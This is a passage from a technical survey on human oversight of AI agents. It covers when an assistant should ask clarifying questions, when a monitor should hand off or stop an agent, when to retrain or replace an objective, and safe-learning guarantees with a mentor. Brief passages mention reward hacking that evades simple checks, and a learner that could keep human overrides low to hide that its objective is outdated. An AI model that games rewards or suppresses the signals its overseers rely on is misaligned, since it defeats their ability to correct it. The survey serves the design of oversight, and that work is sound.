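| Information gain | 8.2 | 0.529 | 9.3 | 0.556 |
| Entropy rule | 3.9 | 0.522 | 11.9 | 0.541 |
| Plain reasoning | 3.8 | 0.541 | 5.1 | 0.568 |
| Answer at once | 0 | 0.495 | 0 | 0.495 |

REVOIR was the only method that needed less work from the user once corrections were possible, and it did so at six of the seven word limits tested. At the tightest limit, the total work rose slightly, from 1.9 to 2.2. Correctness differed little, with plain reasoning close to REVOIR, so the main benefit was less work for the user.

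Giving a reasoning model more time to think did not have the same effect. GPT-5.4-mini asked very few questions at higher reasoning settings, and its answers did not improve consistently. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite did best when it listed answers to several interpretations at once instead of asking questions. The scoring did not penalise length, so it ignored the effort of reading four answers to find one.

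#### Results on household tasks

In a second test, the assistant planned cooking tasks for users with hidden preferences, such as wanting non-dairy milk. The ranges cover both new users and users whose preferences were available as training data or examples.

| Method | Preferences satisfied | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 28–29% | 0 |
| Fine-tuned clarification policy | 43–44% | 10 |
| Always ask | 51–52% | 22 |
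| REVOIR without examples | 49–52% | 2 |
| REVOIR with examples | 56–59% | 2 |
| Assistant told the true preferences | 66% | 0 |

REVOIR satisfied far more preferences than the fine-tuned policy while asking roughly a fifth as many questions. Much of this advantage came from how it represented its belief about preferences. The results in the table are for a version that tracked the probability of each preference separately. A version that tracked complete sets of preferences, using the same decision rule and no examples, satisfied only 33–36% of preferences, about the same as ordinary prompting. The penalty for asking a question was also set close to zero, so this test provides little evidence of how well REVOIR weighs such penalties.

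Language models simulated all the users in these experiments. As a check, nine people read logged conversations from the first test and judged whether the final answer would have satisfied them. They agreed with the simulated user in 72 of 89 cases, but they accepted 10 of the 18 answers that it had rejected. Real users may therefore send fewer corrections than the simulation suggests, either because they are satisfied sooner or because they let mistakes pass.

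### When help cannot rescue the task

A person or a stronger system can also take over the task instead of answering a question. Many oversight systems for language-model agents estimate the probability that the agent will fail and intervene when that probability crosses a threshold. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Calibration Is Not Control* that even an accurate estimate of this probability is the wrong basis for deciding when to intervene.

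Suppose an agent faces two tasks, and in each it will fail with probability 0.82 if it continues. Success is worth 1, failure $-1$, and quitting 0, while a handoff to an expert subtracts 0.05 from the outcome. Continuing is therefore worth $-0.64$ in both tasks. In the first, the expert would succeed, so the handoff is worth 0.95. In the second, the agent has already done something irreversible and the expert would fail too, so the handoff is worth $-1.05$ and the best choice is to quit. A rule that uses only the failure probability must treat the two tasks alike. Recalibrating that probability doesn't help, because both tasks would still receive the same value.

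The quantity that matters is the *intervention advantage*,

$$\tau_i(h)=Q_i(h)-Q_{\text{continue}}(h)$$

where $h$ is the history so far and each $Q$ is the expected utility of an option, including its costs. If the only choice is whether to intervene, the system should do so when $\tau_i$ is positive. If it can also quit, it has to compare the values of all the options. In their survey of the field, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, likewise treat this advantage as the key quantity. They also found that agents' own statements of confidence did not consistently predict success better than a simple baseline.

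#### Changing only the training target

Ordinary records contain only the outcome of the option the system took. Zhang and colleagues obtained the outcomes of the other options in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. They replayed each run to a chosen point and then tried every option from there: continue, hand off to an expert planner, or quit. They measured regret as the utility lost compared with the best option at each point.

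They then trained several monitors that differed only in what they learned to predict. All had the same 26 inputs, type of model and procedure for setting thresholds.

| Training target | Regret |
|---|---|
| Whether the agent fails if it continues | 0.51 |
| Utility of continuing | 0.45 |
| Intervention advantage | 0.15 |
| Whether the intervention succeeds | 0.12 |
| Utility of the intervention | 0.09 |

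Predicting the advantage worked slightly worse than predicting the utility of the intervention, because the difference between two utilities may be close to zero even when both are very negative and it would be better to quit. A monitor that predicted both utilities separately had the lowest regret, 0.07.

When Zhang and colleagues recalibrated the agent's confidence score, the score's calibration error fell from 0.463 to 0.006, but the agent's regret stayed at 0.318. Among points with a failure score above 0.7, intervening was the best choice in 46% of cases and quitting in 48%, and the two kinds of case were mixed together along the scale.

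#### The 300-task test

The expert planner was unusually strong, so in another test, on 300 new tasks, GPT-5.4 took over after a handoff. Each step now carried a penalty of 0.01. The test compared the system trained on intervention outcomes with one triggered by predicted failure.

| Policy | Handed off | Succeeded | Failed | Quit | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never hand off | 0% | 24% | 76% | 0% | −0.72 |
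| Always hand off | 100% | 40% | 60% | 0% | −0.39 |
| Triggered by predicted failure | 48% | 37% | 36% | 27% | −0.15 |
| Trained on intervention outcomes | 35% | 45% | 27% | 28% | 0.02 |

The system trained on intervention outcomes handed off less often and succeeded more often. Its average utility was still only 0.03 above that of quitting every task after one step, because a failure subtracted as much utility as a success added. The test doesn't show how much of the improvement came from better handoffs rather than better decisions about when to stop.

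The benefit depends on what the intervention can do. Having the model check its own answer, one such intervention, produced small gains on two sets of reasoning questions, and on one of them the gain was not clearly different from zero. At the other extreme, if an intervention always succeeds, the probability of failure is the only information the system needs.

The training method requires an environment that designers can rewind. Trying both continuation and handoff to a human took about twice as long as trying continuation alone, although in a related experiment a quarter of the extra trials gave 92% of the benefit. A hospital cannot rewind events in a corridor to see whether a nurse would have prevented a collision, so it would need a simulator that predicts what both the robot and the nurse would do.

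### What an intervention costs

The cost of an intervention has several parts, and a rule that counts only the person's time will intervene too often.

- *Human time and effort.* REVOIR charges for the words a user has to read and write. The type of help matters too. On a 100-point workload scale, Merker and colleagues' participants rated the physical demand of answering questions at 4, while a separate group who guided a robot's arm by hand rated it at 32. The difference in overall workload was not statistically significant.
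- *Delay.* An answer may arrive too late to be useful. Myers and colleagues assume that users answer instantly, which they admit is a problem for city driving, and they suggest predicting the need for a question several steps ahead. If waiting reduces the possible gain from the risky action from 10 to 9, the value of an answer that is right 80% of the time falls from 2.2 to about 1.5.
- *Lost performance.* The person who takes over may be slower or more cautious than the agent. If a nurse drives the hospital robot slowly on a dry floor, each slot earns 0.6 instead of 0.9. Stopping a task also gives up whatever chance it had of succeeding.
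- *Errors introduced by the intervention.* In the 300-task test, always handing off led to fewer successes than handing off selectively, which suggests that some handoffs lost tasks that the original agent would have finished. A 5% chance that asking for help causes an accident costing 50 amounts to an expected loss of 2.5, more than the 2.2 that the answer is worth.

The 2.2 figure already accounts for wrong answers, so designers should not subtract those losses again. They should subtract any harm done by asking or taking over, because the figure leaves it out.

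None of these experiments measured how much an interruption burdened the person interrupted. Myers and colleagues chose their threshold to produce a suitable number of questions, and Zhang and colleagues set the penalty for a handoff at 0.05. On ALFWorld, training on intervention outcomes still helped at all 25 combinations of penalties they tried, but the decision in a single case can depend heavily on the penalty: the agent should consult the person who is right 80% of the time if the penalty for asking is 2, but not if it is 3. The calculation also requires a finite penalty for the worst mistake. For mistakes that nobody can undo, some researchers instead prove limits on how often an agent must ask a mentor.

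## When to replace the current objective or policy

A nurse who takes over from the hospital robot can correct only that trip. If the robot is working from an outdated objective or policy, the same problem will return on the next trip, and at some point the hospital should replace the objective or policy. Timing matters because a replacement requires retraining, redeployment and cautious trials of the new settings, and may turn out to be a mistake, whereas updating the robot's belief takes only one application of Bayes' rule.

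*Cost-sensitive retraining via posterior learning debt* (2026) describes a system with two separate posteriors. The deployed posterior makes the predictions, while the shadow posterior takes in all the new data, and the gap between them helps determine when a refresh is worthwhile. Refreshing too early wastes computing and checking and disrupts users, while refreshing too late lets stale predictions accumulate. *When to Retrain* (2026) adds that the old model stays in use on changed data until its replacement is ready.

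### The cost of waiting a day

Suppose frail patients may have moved onto the robot's corridor. If they have, the objective is outdated because its weight of 5 on near-collisions is too low. The probability of this is 0.3, and the hospital will know for certain tomorrow. Changing the objective now incurs a loss of 20. If the hospital waits, it incurs that loss only if the objective is outdated, but then it also loses 10 from the day's delay. The expected loss from waiting is $0.3\times(10+20)=9$, so the hospital should wait.

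Now suppose that a day with an outdated objective carries a 50% chance of an accident costing 100. The expected loss from a day's delay is then 50, so waiting costs $0.3\times(50+20)=21$, and changing now is better because it costs 20. In general, if a change costs $C$ and a day's delay costs $D$, waiting is better when the probability that the objective is outdated is below $C/(C+D)$. This threshold is 0.67 in the first case and 0.29 in the second.

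*Retraining as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2026) proposes a similar rule: retrain when the probability of a shift exceeds the cost of retraining divided by the cost of failing to retrain. The cost of failing to retrain must include the 20 for changing the objective, because a hospital that waits and finds the objective outdated still has to pay for the change. The correct threshold is therefore $20/70$, or 0.29. It is easy to leave out the 20 and divide by 50 instead, which gives a threshold of 0.4, and the hospital would then wrongly wait in the second case.

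The best choice can also depend on the harm a mistaken change would do and on the hospital's other options. If a mistaken change adds a loss of 15, changing now has an expected cost of $20+0.7\times15=30.5$, and waiting is better even with the risk of an accident. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) assigns separate costs to retraining, alerting a person and returning to an earlier version. If parking the robot for the day costs 5, parking it and then changing the objective only if necessary has an expected cost of $5+0.3\times20=11$, which is better than either changing now or letting the robot drive.

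These figures are averages. If the chance of an accident were 40%, waiting would have an average loss of 18, slightly lower than the loss from changing the objective. But waiting would end in an accident 12% of the time, so the worst 10% of cases would all be accidents. A hospital that planned for those cases would change the objective now.

### Detecting a change at an unknown time

Evidence of a change usually arrives gradually and is noisy. The theory of *quickest change detection* addresses this problem. Halme and Koivunen (2026), in *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection*, trace the theory to industrial quality control in the 1920s and 1930s and credit the first optimal Bayesian methods to Albert Shiryaev in the 1960s.

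In the Bayesian version, a change happens at an unknown time $\nu$. In each period, if it has not happened yet, it happens with probability $\rho$. Observations follow one known distribution, $f_0$, before the change and another, $f_1$, after it. The decision-maker picks a rule for the time $T$ at which to declare a change, and the best rule minimises

$$P(T<\nu)+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[(T-\nu)^+\big]$$

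The first term is the probability of a false alarm. The second is the expected delay, with a penalty of $\lambda$ per period. Let $p_n$ be the probability, after $n$ observations, that the change has happened. It follows the recursion

$$\tilde p=p_{n-1}+(1-p_{n-1})\rho,\qquad p_n=\frac{\tilde p\,L}{\tilde p\,L+(1-\tilde p)},\qquad L=\frac{f_1(X_n)}{f_0(X_n)}$$

The first step allows for a change since the last observation, and the second is Bayes' rule.

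Suppose nurses override the robot on 10% of days if its objective is current and on 40% if it is outdated, and the objective has a 1% chance of becoming outdated each day. $L$ is then 4 on a day with an override and 2/3 on a quiet day, meaning one without an override. If the objective is known to be current at the start, overrides on five successive days raise the probability that it is outdated to 0.04, 0.17, 0.46, 0.78 and 0.93. A quiet day after the third override would lower the probability from 0.46 to 0.37. During a long quiet period, it settles at about 0.02 instead of zero, because the objective may have become outdated only recently.

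#### Why a threshold is optimal

Shiryaev proved that the best rule declares a change as soon as $p_n$ reaches a fixed threshold. Krishnamurthy (2015), in *Structural Results for Partially Observed Markov Decision Processes*, gives a short proof, which has four steps:

1. Declaring a change now costs $1-p$, the probability of a false alarm. This is a straight line in $p$.
2. Any fixed plan for the future has one expected cost if the change has happened and another if it has not. Its overall cost is the average of the two, weighted by $p$ and $1-p$, which is also a straight line. The lowest achievable cost is the minimum of many straight lines, so it is a concave curve, one that never dips below the chord between two of its points.
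3. If declaring is best at two values of $p$, the curve meets the line from step 1 at both. Between them, concavity keeps the curve on or above that line. It cannot be above the line, because declaring is always an option. Declaring is therefore best at every value in between.
4. At $p=1$, declaring costs nothing and waiting costs $\lambda$. The values at which declaring is best therefore form an unbroken range that ends at 1.

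The exact threshold usually has to be found numerically, but two bounds help. A threshold of $1-\alpha$ keeps the probability of a false alarm at or below $\alpha$. The best threshold is also never above $1/(1+\lambda)$, because the expected loss is at least $\lambda p$ from waiting and $1-p$ from declaring a change. If the hospital assigns a loss of 20 to a needless change and 10 to each day's delay, then $\lambda=0.5$ and the threshold is at most 0.67. This matches the threshold from the earlier example, where waiting one day revealed the truth. With noisier evidence, waiting is less useful and the threshold is lower.

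Fewer false alarms mean longer delays. Banerjee, Liu and How (2016), in *Quickest Change Detection Approach to Optimal Control in Markov Decision Processes*, give the average delay for a small false-alarm probability $\alpha$ as roughly

$$\frac{|\log\alpha|}{I+|\log(1-\rho)|}$$

where $I$ is the average of $\log L$ per period after the change. With the nurses' override rates, $I$ is 0.31, so making false alarms ten times rarer adds about seven days.

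#### What the theorem assumes

The theorem requires a constant chance of change in each period, independent observations with known distributions before and after the change, and fixed penalties for a false alarm and for each period of delay. *Exactly Optimal Quickest Change Detection of Markov Chains* (2023) shows that a simple threshold is still optimal when each observation depends on the one before. Krishnamurthy (2017), in *POMDP Structural Results for Controlled Sensing*, extends the result to delay penalties that are concave functions of the belief, but notes that it can fail when the false-alarm penalty is nonlinear.

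The best threshold for switching controllers can vary with the situation. *Controlling a Markov Decision Process with an Abrupt Change* (2022) proves this for a system whose dynamics change suddenly. The hospital robot might need a lower threshold in a crowded corridor than in an empty one. Harm from delay can also compound, as when one failure sets off others in a power grid. For such cases, Halme and Koivunen describe a penalty that grows exponentially with delay and an optimal rule that needs no prior over the time of the change.

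### When each inspection costs money

The hospital can observe the overrides without extra work, but an audit takes staff time because they must review recent trips and judge whether the objective still fits. In *When to look at a noisy Markov chain in sequential decision making*, Krishnamurthy (2012) penalizes each look, as well as false alarms and delay. After each look, the decision-maker either declares a change or chooses when to look next, for example in 1, 3, 5 or 10 periods.

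Under suitable conditions, the best plan is to check rarely while a change is unlikely, check more often as it becomes more likely, and declare a change once its probability is high enough. With four possible intervals between checks, four probability thresholds define the plan. In an example that violates the conditions, the best interval does not always get shorter as the probability rises.

The best interval between audits is shorter when an outdated objective does more harm. Suppose each audit causes a loss of 5 and always reveals whether the objective is outdated. The objective has a 1% chance of becoming outdated each day, and an outdated objective causes a loss of 10 a day. With an audit every $D$ days, the average daily loss is about $5/D+0.05D$, which is lowest at ten days. If accidents raise the loss from an outdated objective to 50 a day, the best interval falls to between four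 and five days.

#### Scheduling reviews in advance

Sometimes people have to set the review dates before the work begins. Luo and Ding (2026), in *Nonuniformity Principle in Human-AI Coworking*, consider an AI agent that builds something, such as a report, in $T$ steps, with time for only $K$ human reviews. They assume that the agent's expected error grows with each step since the last review, and that a review reduces the error in the steps since the previous review to a fixed fraction of its size. Each review covers the whole draft so far, so later reviews take more effort.

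In the best schedule, the gaps between reviews provably never shrink as the work goes on, because lengthening an early gap delays every later review and makes each more expensive, while lengthening a late gap affects fewer reviews. If reviews are free, the gaps are nearly equal.

In a ten-step process with three reviews that each halve the error, the reviews should follow steps 3, 6 and 9 if reviewing carries no penalty. If the penalty for reading one step is 0.6 times the error that each further unreviewed step adds, the algorithm places the reviews after steps 1, 4 and 8. Once that ratio exceeds 6, all three reviews should come after the first three steps.

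Luo and Ding tested fixed schedules on 40 related-work sections for research papers and on ten web pages. Language models served as the worker, the reviewer and the judge, and the judge scored quality from 1 to 10.

| Reviews after steps | Paper quality | Tokens read per paper | Web page quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.93 | 0 | 4.36 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 4.86 | 511 | 6.21 |
| 1, 3, 6 | 4.94 | 819 | 7.74 |
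| 1, 4, 9 | 5.06 | 1,122 | 7.04 |
| 2, 5, 8 | 5.01 | 1,180 | 7.56 |
| 7, 8, 9 | 5.05 | 1,797 | 6.58 |

Reviewing clearly helped, whatever the schedule. On the papers, the five schedules with reviews differed by little more than the standard errors of 0.12 to 0.18, so the main reason to review early is that it saves reading. On the web pages, one of the two schedules with growing gaps between reviews scored highest, but the other scored below the schedule with nearly even gaps.

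The principle also relies on a review being able to repair earlier steps, as when a reviewer corrects the first page of a draft, but an audit cannot undo a collision. If the hospital's audits cover only the trips since the previous audit, later audits need not take more work, so the reason for scheduling reviews early no longer applies.

### Learning when to retrain

Change detection needs a description of the data after a change, which an organisation may not have. Two methods for predictive models instead use past or simulated data to learn when to retrain.

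#### Comparing future costs

*When to retrain a machine learning model* (Regol, Schwinn and colleagues, 2025) introduces UPF, a method that starts from a few past datasets and the models trained on them. At each date, UPF forecasts the accuracy of the current model and of models not yet trained. The forecast is a simple regression on when each model was trained, when it will be used and how far the data have shifted. UPF then estimates the distribution of total future cost with and without retraining now, and retrains if the 95% quantile is lower with retraining.

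Across a range of retraining costs, UPF had the lowest total cost on six of the seven datasets tested. Two of the datasets were artificial and five were real, including electricity prices, flight delays and wildlife photographs. On flight delays, an earlier cost-aware method called CARA did slightly better.

On the electricity data, UPF retrained less often when the retraining cost was higher. A retraining cost of 1 equals the cost of getting every prediction wrong for one period. At a retraining cost of 0.9, UPF retrained 0.1 times per run on average, for a total cost of 2.69, compared with 2.68 for the best schedule chosen with hindsight. At a retraining cost of 0.1, UPF retrained 2.5 times for a total cost of 2.24, while the hindsight schedule retrained 5.6 times for a total cost of 1.93. UPF therefore retrained too rarely at the lower retraining cost, but it still did better than the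 alternatives. Methods that retrain whenever they detect a shift did so equally often at both retraining costs.

A 95% quantile works well when losses are bounded, as they are for classification errors. With rare accidents, it has the same weakness as in the robot's choice of route. If waiting carried a 4% chance of an accident, the size of the loss from that accident would not affect UPF's decision.

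#### Practising on simulated drift

*AMUSE* (Chislett, Vallejos and colleagues, 2024) trains a policy before any real change occurs, using reinforcement learning, to decide when to update a model. Designers describe how they expect the data to drift, and the policy practises on many simulated histories. Its reward is the accuracy gained by each update minus a penalty for updating, and its inputs include recent accuracy and the time since the last update. The "static" version stops learning when it goes into use, while the "dynamic" version continues.

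The AMUSE experiments used only simulated data, in 50 runs of 500 steps. The drift matched the training simulation in one experiment, while in the other the simulation left out some variables, underestimated the drift and ignored sudden jumps. The table gives the total accuracy over all 500 steps, minus 0.1 for each update.

| Updating rule | Correct simulation | Wrong simulation |
|---|---|---|
| AMUSE, dynamic | 345.3 | 336.3 |
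| AMUSE, static | 345.4 | 335.6 |
| Drift detector HDDM | 340.8 | 332.4 |
| Drift detector DDM | 340.0 | 332.2 |
| Evenly spaced | 338.0 | 328.9 |
| Every step | 302.2 | 293.4 |
| Never | 263.8 | 263.8 |

Most of the benefit came from updating at all, not from when the updates happened. With a correct simulation, evenly spaced updates gained 74 points over never updating, and AMUSE's better timing added only seven more with about the same number of updates. With the wrong simulation, dynamic AMUSE averaged 26 updates per run, about as many as DDM and fewer than half HDDM's 58. Chislett and colleagues describe this lead as marginal.

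### From predictions to rewards

UPF and AMUSE are methods for deciding when to retrain classifiers, and neither paper tests an agent whose reward may be outdated. Part of their reasoning still applies to the hospital, which also has to weigh the drawbacks of a change against the losses from delay, and can keep its belief up to date without changing the deployed objective.

However, it is harder to get evidence that a reward needs replacing than evidence that a classifier needs retraining. Airlines soon record which flights were late, so the measured accuracy of a classifier that predicts delays falls when the world changes. The hospital robot's score need not fall when its weight on near-collisions becomes outdated, so the evidence has to come from people, as the override rates did. Retraining a classifier on fresh labels also tends to correct it, while a new reward is only as good as the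 judgement of whoever supplies it.

As training changes a language model's answers, they become less like the ones its reward model learned to judge. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) warns that the reward model's scores can then become unreliable or easier to exploit. It recommends tracking disagreement among independent checks and looking for answers with high rewards but little independent support.

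*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) used a reward-hacking detector to decide when to stop training Llama2-7B, an open language model. With a standard reward model, early stopping substantially improved the results and outperformed training with a penalty for moving away from the original model. This suggests that a stopping rule can limit the damage from a faulty reward, but it does not correct the reward itself.

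### Where a single threshold fails

#### Gradual change

The probability that the intended weight has moved is a poor trigger for replacing the objective, because it does not show how far the weight has moved or whether the move matters. On a dry floor, fast driving is better for any weight on near-collisions below 20. If the weight the hospital intends drifts from 5 to 15, the robot is still right to drive fast, and a change would gain nothing. If it drifts to 40, fast driving is worth only 0.2 per slot, compared with 0.6 for slow driving.

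Krishnamurthy's 2015 tutorial treats a similar problem, in which a machine wears out in several stages. The belief is now a probability for each stage, and the single threshold becomes a boundary between beliefs that favour replacing the machine and those that favour continuing to run it. The proof requires that a worn machine costs more to run, that replacement has a fixed price, and that both the wear and the readings are ordered, with worse readings indicating worse stages. Reward parameters that can drift in several directions may have no such order.

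#### Unobserved failures

If half of the overrides go unrecorded, the recorded rates are 5% and 20% instead of 10% and 40%. A hospital that knows this can still detect the change, but making false alarms ten times rarer now adds 15 days to the detection delay instead of seven. A hospital that doesn't know will keep the original assumptions, under which a 20% override rate looks more like the 10% expected from a current objective than the 40% expected from an outdated one. After a real change, an average day would then count as evidence against a change, and the estimated probability of one might stay low for a long time.

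Some failures don't show up in the monitored data. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) argues that checks on simple states, visit frequencies or fixed constraints are insufficient because reward hacking has moved from surface tricks to deeply internalised strategies. If the data look the same before and after a change, $L$ is always 1 and the probability rises only through $\rho$. With $\rho$ at 1% a day, it reaches 0.9 on day 230 whether or not anything has changed. The threshold rule then depends only on elapsed time, so the hospital needs an audit that examines something other than the monitored data.

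#### Actions that alter the data

The robot's behaviour affects how quickly the hospital can detect a change. If the robot slows down, nurses may have less reason to override it even when its objective is outdated. Banerjee and colleagues show that the policy that earns the most reward can be poor for detecting a change. They propose two thresholds: above the lower one, the agent chooses actions that reveal more about whether a change has happened, and above the upper one, it switches to the new policy. Their method assumes that the agent knows how the world behaves before and after the change.

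An action can affect when the change happens. *Change Acceleration and Detection* (2017) studies treatments that influence this timing and finds that a threshold on the posterior odds is still the best stopping rule. The influence is therefore manageable if the model includes it. If frequent retraining makes a reward outdated sooner, a detector with a constant $\rho$ does not account for that effect.

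Replacement also changes the data that follow. In the machine problem, a new part is certain to be in good condition, so the belief resets to that state. A new objective, however, may be wrong from its first day. If the probability of that is 0.2, overrides on the first two days raise it to 0.81, compared with 0.17 for an objective that was certain to be right at the start. The old override rates may also no longer apply, because nurses who have just seen the robot fail may watch it more closely. A learner that can influence how often people override it could keep the number of overrides low and hide the change.

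## Guarantees when mistakes cannot be undone

A hospital that replaces its robot's objective too late can still prevent further accidents but cannot undo a fatal one. If each trip is independently safe with probability 0.999, the chance of 1,000 safe trips in a row is $0.999^{1000}$, or about 0.37. To raise that chance to 0.99, the probability of an accident on each trip would have to fall about a hundredfold, from 0.001 to 0.00001.

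Ordinary learning guarantees permit far too many mistakes for settings where mistakes cannot be undone. The regret bound for posterior sampling, for example, allows total regret to keep growing. Such a bound is reassuring only if later success can make up for an early mistake. Most proofs assume that it can, for instance because the agent is reset after each episode or can reach any state from any other.

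Without such an assumption, trial and error cannot work. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) describes a "Heaven or Hell" problem with two untried actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. The agent cannot tell which is which without trying one. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) starts from the result that an agent certain to become optimal in every environment must eventually try every sequence of actions, including those that destroy it. The agent therefore needs another source of knowledge, such as a mentor, which is a person or trusted policy that it can consult or hand control to.

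### A pessimistic agent with a mentor

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, designed an idealised Bayesian agent for environments that may contain traps and never repeat a state. It considers a countable set of world-models, each of which predicts observations and rewards from the whole history so far. At each step, the agent does the following:

1. *Update.* It applies Bayes' rule to its belief over world-models and to a second belief over the policies its mentor might be following.
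2. *Keep the most probable models.* It adds world-models in order of posterior probability until their total exceeds a chosen level $\beta$, such as 0.95.
3. *Plan for the worst of them.* It finds the policy whose lowest value across these models is highest.
4. *Decide whether to defer.* It draws one world-model and one mentor policy from its beliefs and calculates how well that policy would do in that world. If the result beats the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if the worst-case value is zero, the mentor chooses the action.

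#### Events that have never happened

The main safety theorem concerns any event $E$ that has not yet happened, such as the robot driving into the room with the MRI scanner. If $\beta$ is close enough to 1, the agent will probably never cause $E$ unless the mentor has caused it first.

The proof compares the true environment $\mu$ with an imaginary copy, $\mu_E$, which behaves identically until $E$ happens and then gives zero reward forever. Until then, the two make the same predictions, so no data can favour one over the other. The posterior probability of $\mu$ may fall through bad luck, but the chance that it ever drops to $1/c$ of its prior value is at most $1/c$. The copy therefore probably keeps enough weight to stay among the models the agent plans for. While it does, any action that causes $E$ has a worst-case value of zero. The agent will prefer any plan with a positive worst-case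 value, and if there is none, it defers. If $w(\mu_E)$ is the prior probability of the copy, then

$$P(\text{the agent is the first to cause }E)\ \le\ \frac{1-\beta}{w(\mu_E)}$$

If the copy has a prior probability of one in a million, $\beta$ must be 0.99999999 to keep this risk below 1%. Cohen and Hutter point out that letting the mentor control some initial steps could raise the probabilities of both the true model and the copy.

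The theorem's great advantage is that nobody has to describe $E$ in advance or even be able to recognise it. For the same reason, the agent also avoids harmless events that have not happened before. The protection covers only the first occurrence of $E$. If the mentor once drives the robot into the scanner room and rewards continue, those rewards refute $\mu_E$, and the agent may then go in by itself.

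#### Matching the mentor

Two further results hold despite this caution. With probability 1, the value of the agent's policy eventually at least matches that of the mentor's policy, and the probability that the agent defers to the mentor tends to zero.

The proof relies on the fact that any world-model that keeps a lasting share of the belief eventually predicts the consequences of the agent's behaviour correctly. If the mentor's policy stayed better by some fixed amount, the agent would keep sampling models in which this was true, keep deferring, and so learn where the mentor's actions lead. Its worst-case estimate for the mentor's policy would then become accurate, and because the agent picks the policy with the best worst-case value, it would do at least as well by itself. Once the mentor's policy is no longer better, the random margin makes deferral increasingly rare. The agent can also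 surpass its mentor. For example, if the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between actions worth 1 and 0.5, the agent learns to take the better action more than half the time, whatever the level of pessimism.

These theorems assume that the agent's sets of models contain the true environment and the mentor's policy, and that real rewards never fall below some positive minimum. The safety theorem also needs $\mu_E$ in the set, so Cohen and Hutter include every world-model computable within certain time and memory limits. They give no rate at which the agent catches up with its mentor. They also compare the two from the agent's current situation, so after a fatal crash, when neither could achieve much, the agent would count as matching the mentor. The performance result therefore offers no protection without the result on unprecedented events.

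#### A simpler agent with a rate

Ebtekar and Cohen get a similar effect by changing what the agent believes about rewards. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior allows for a large negative reward, $-L$. After a long run of good rewards, the agent has little to gain from trying anything new but much to lose. It hands control to a mentor whenever its expected value falls to $-1$. With $L=999$, a 0.2% chance of receiving $-L$ forever is enough to trigger the handover.

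The prior covers every computable environment, including those in which some new event sets off the terrible reward, and gives more weight to events with short descriptions. If $K(E)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that recognises $E$, and $L\ge2^{K(E)+C}$ for a certain constant $C$, then the agent never causes $E$ before a mentor does. This result has no failure probability, but each extra bit in the description of $E$ doubles the required $L$, and so doubles the part of the bound on how often the agent hands over for safety that is proportional to $L$.

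The agent also hands control to a mentor at random times to learn from it, and these handovers become rarer but longer. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that, over $T$ steps, the number of steps at which the agent does noticeably worse than its best mentor grows only slightly faster than $T^{2/3}$. But the schedule in their theorem reduces mentor control slowly. With a discount of 0.99, mentors would still control about 70% of steps after a million steps, and their share would not fall below 10% until about 50 billion steps.

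### Asking for help without a posterior

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, avoid Bayesian inference because posteriors are so hard to compute in complex environments. In their model, the agent sees an input $x_t$ and chooses an action $y_t$. The payoff $\mu_t(x_t,y_t)$ is the chance of getting through that step without a catastrophe, given that none has happened before. The product of the payoffs is therefore the chance of surviving the whole run. If $\pi^m$ is the mentor's policy, the regret is

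$$R_T=\prod_{t=1}^T\mu_t\big(x_t,\pi^m(x_t)\big)-\prod_{t=1}^T\mu_t(x_t,y_t)$$

The usual goal, an average regret that tends to zero, is too weak when mistakes cannot be undone. Plaut and colleagues require the total regret to tend to zero as the planned length of the run grows.

The agent never observes payoffs, because in reality people see whether a catastrophe happened and not how likely it was. It learns only by asking the mentor what to do. To carry an answer over to new inputs, it relies on *local generalisation*: using the mentor's action from a similar input changes the chance of safety by at most $L$ times the distance between the two inputs. (This $L$ has nothing to do with the terrible reward.)

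#### Why some questions are not enough

The first theorem shows that if an agent asks the mentor on a vanishing share of steps, its worst-case regret tends to 1, even when the mentor is perfectly safe. The proof divides the inputs into many small sections and picks the safe action in each one independently, so an answer in one section gives no information about the others.

With a million steps, 10,000 sections and $L=1$, a wrong action adds at most a 1 in 20,000 chance of catastrophe, and 1 in 40,000 on average. An agent that has asked in only a few sections will be wrong about half the time, so its chance of finishing the run without a catastrophe is about four in a million.

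A Bayesian agent whose prior treats the sections as independent would have to guess in the same way. Only a prior that links the sections could help, and the designers would need grounds for believing that the link exists.

#### When regret and questions both vanish

The positive theorem also requires the mentor's policy to belong to a known class that is simple enough to learn when mistakes are harmless. The class qualifies if it has a finite *Littlestone dimension*, which limits how many mistakes an adversary can force on a good learner. A finite *VC dimension*, which limits how many patterns the policies can fit, is a weaker requirement, and it is enough if the inputs are not too concentrated on a few points.

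The algorithm gives each candidate policy a weight and lowers the weight when the policy disagrees with the mentor. It usually follows a policy drawn according to these weights, but sometimes asks the mentor at random. It also asks whenever the current input is too far from every earlier input for which the mentor recommended the proposed action. The weights limit the number of mistakes, and the distance check limits the danger of each one. The weights resemble a posterior over policies, but the agent needs no model of how its actions affect the world.

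With $n$ input dimensions, and ignoring logarithmic factors, the regret shrinks as $T^{-1/(2n+1)}$ and the share of steps on which the agent asks a question shrinks as $T^{-1/(4n+2)}$. Cutting that share tenfold requires a run a million times longer with one dimension and $10^{42}$ times longer with ten. The theorem shows that an agent can become self-sufficient without becoming dangerous, but it does not guarantee that this will happen in a useful amount of time.

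#### Earning reward as well as surviving

The 2025 extension by Plaut and colleagues covers agents that must also collect reward, in MDPs with infinitely many states, irreversible changes and no resets. Regret compares the agent's reward with that of a mentor who starts from the same state but follows its own path, so if the agent crashes, its regret includes all the reward it later misses. Both the regret and the number of questions the agent asks the mentor grow more slowly than the number of steps.

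The first stage of the proof converts a learner that receives the right answer after every step into one that receives a random sample of answers. The second adds the distance check. The third keeps the algorithm unchanged and extends its safety guarantee to every suitable payoff function, which is possible because the agent never observes payoffs. One such function is built from the probabilities of moving between states, and applying the guarantee to it limits how far the agent's path can drift from the mentor's.

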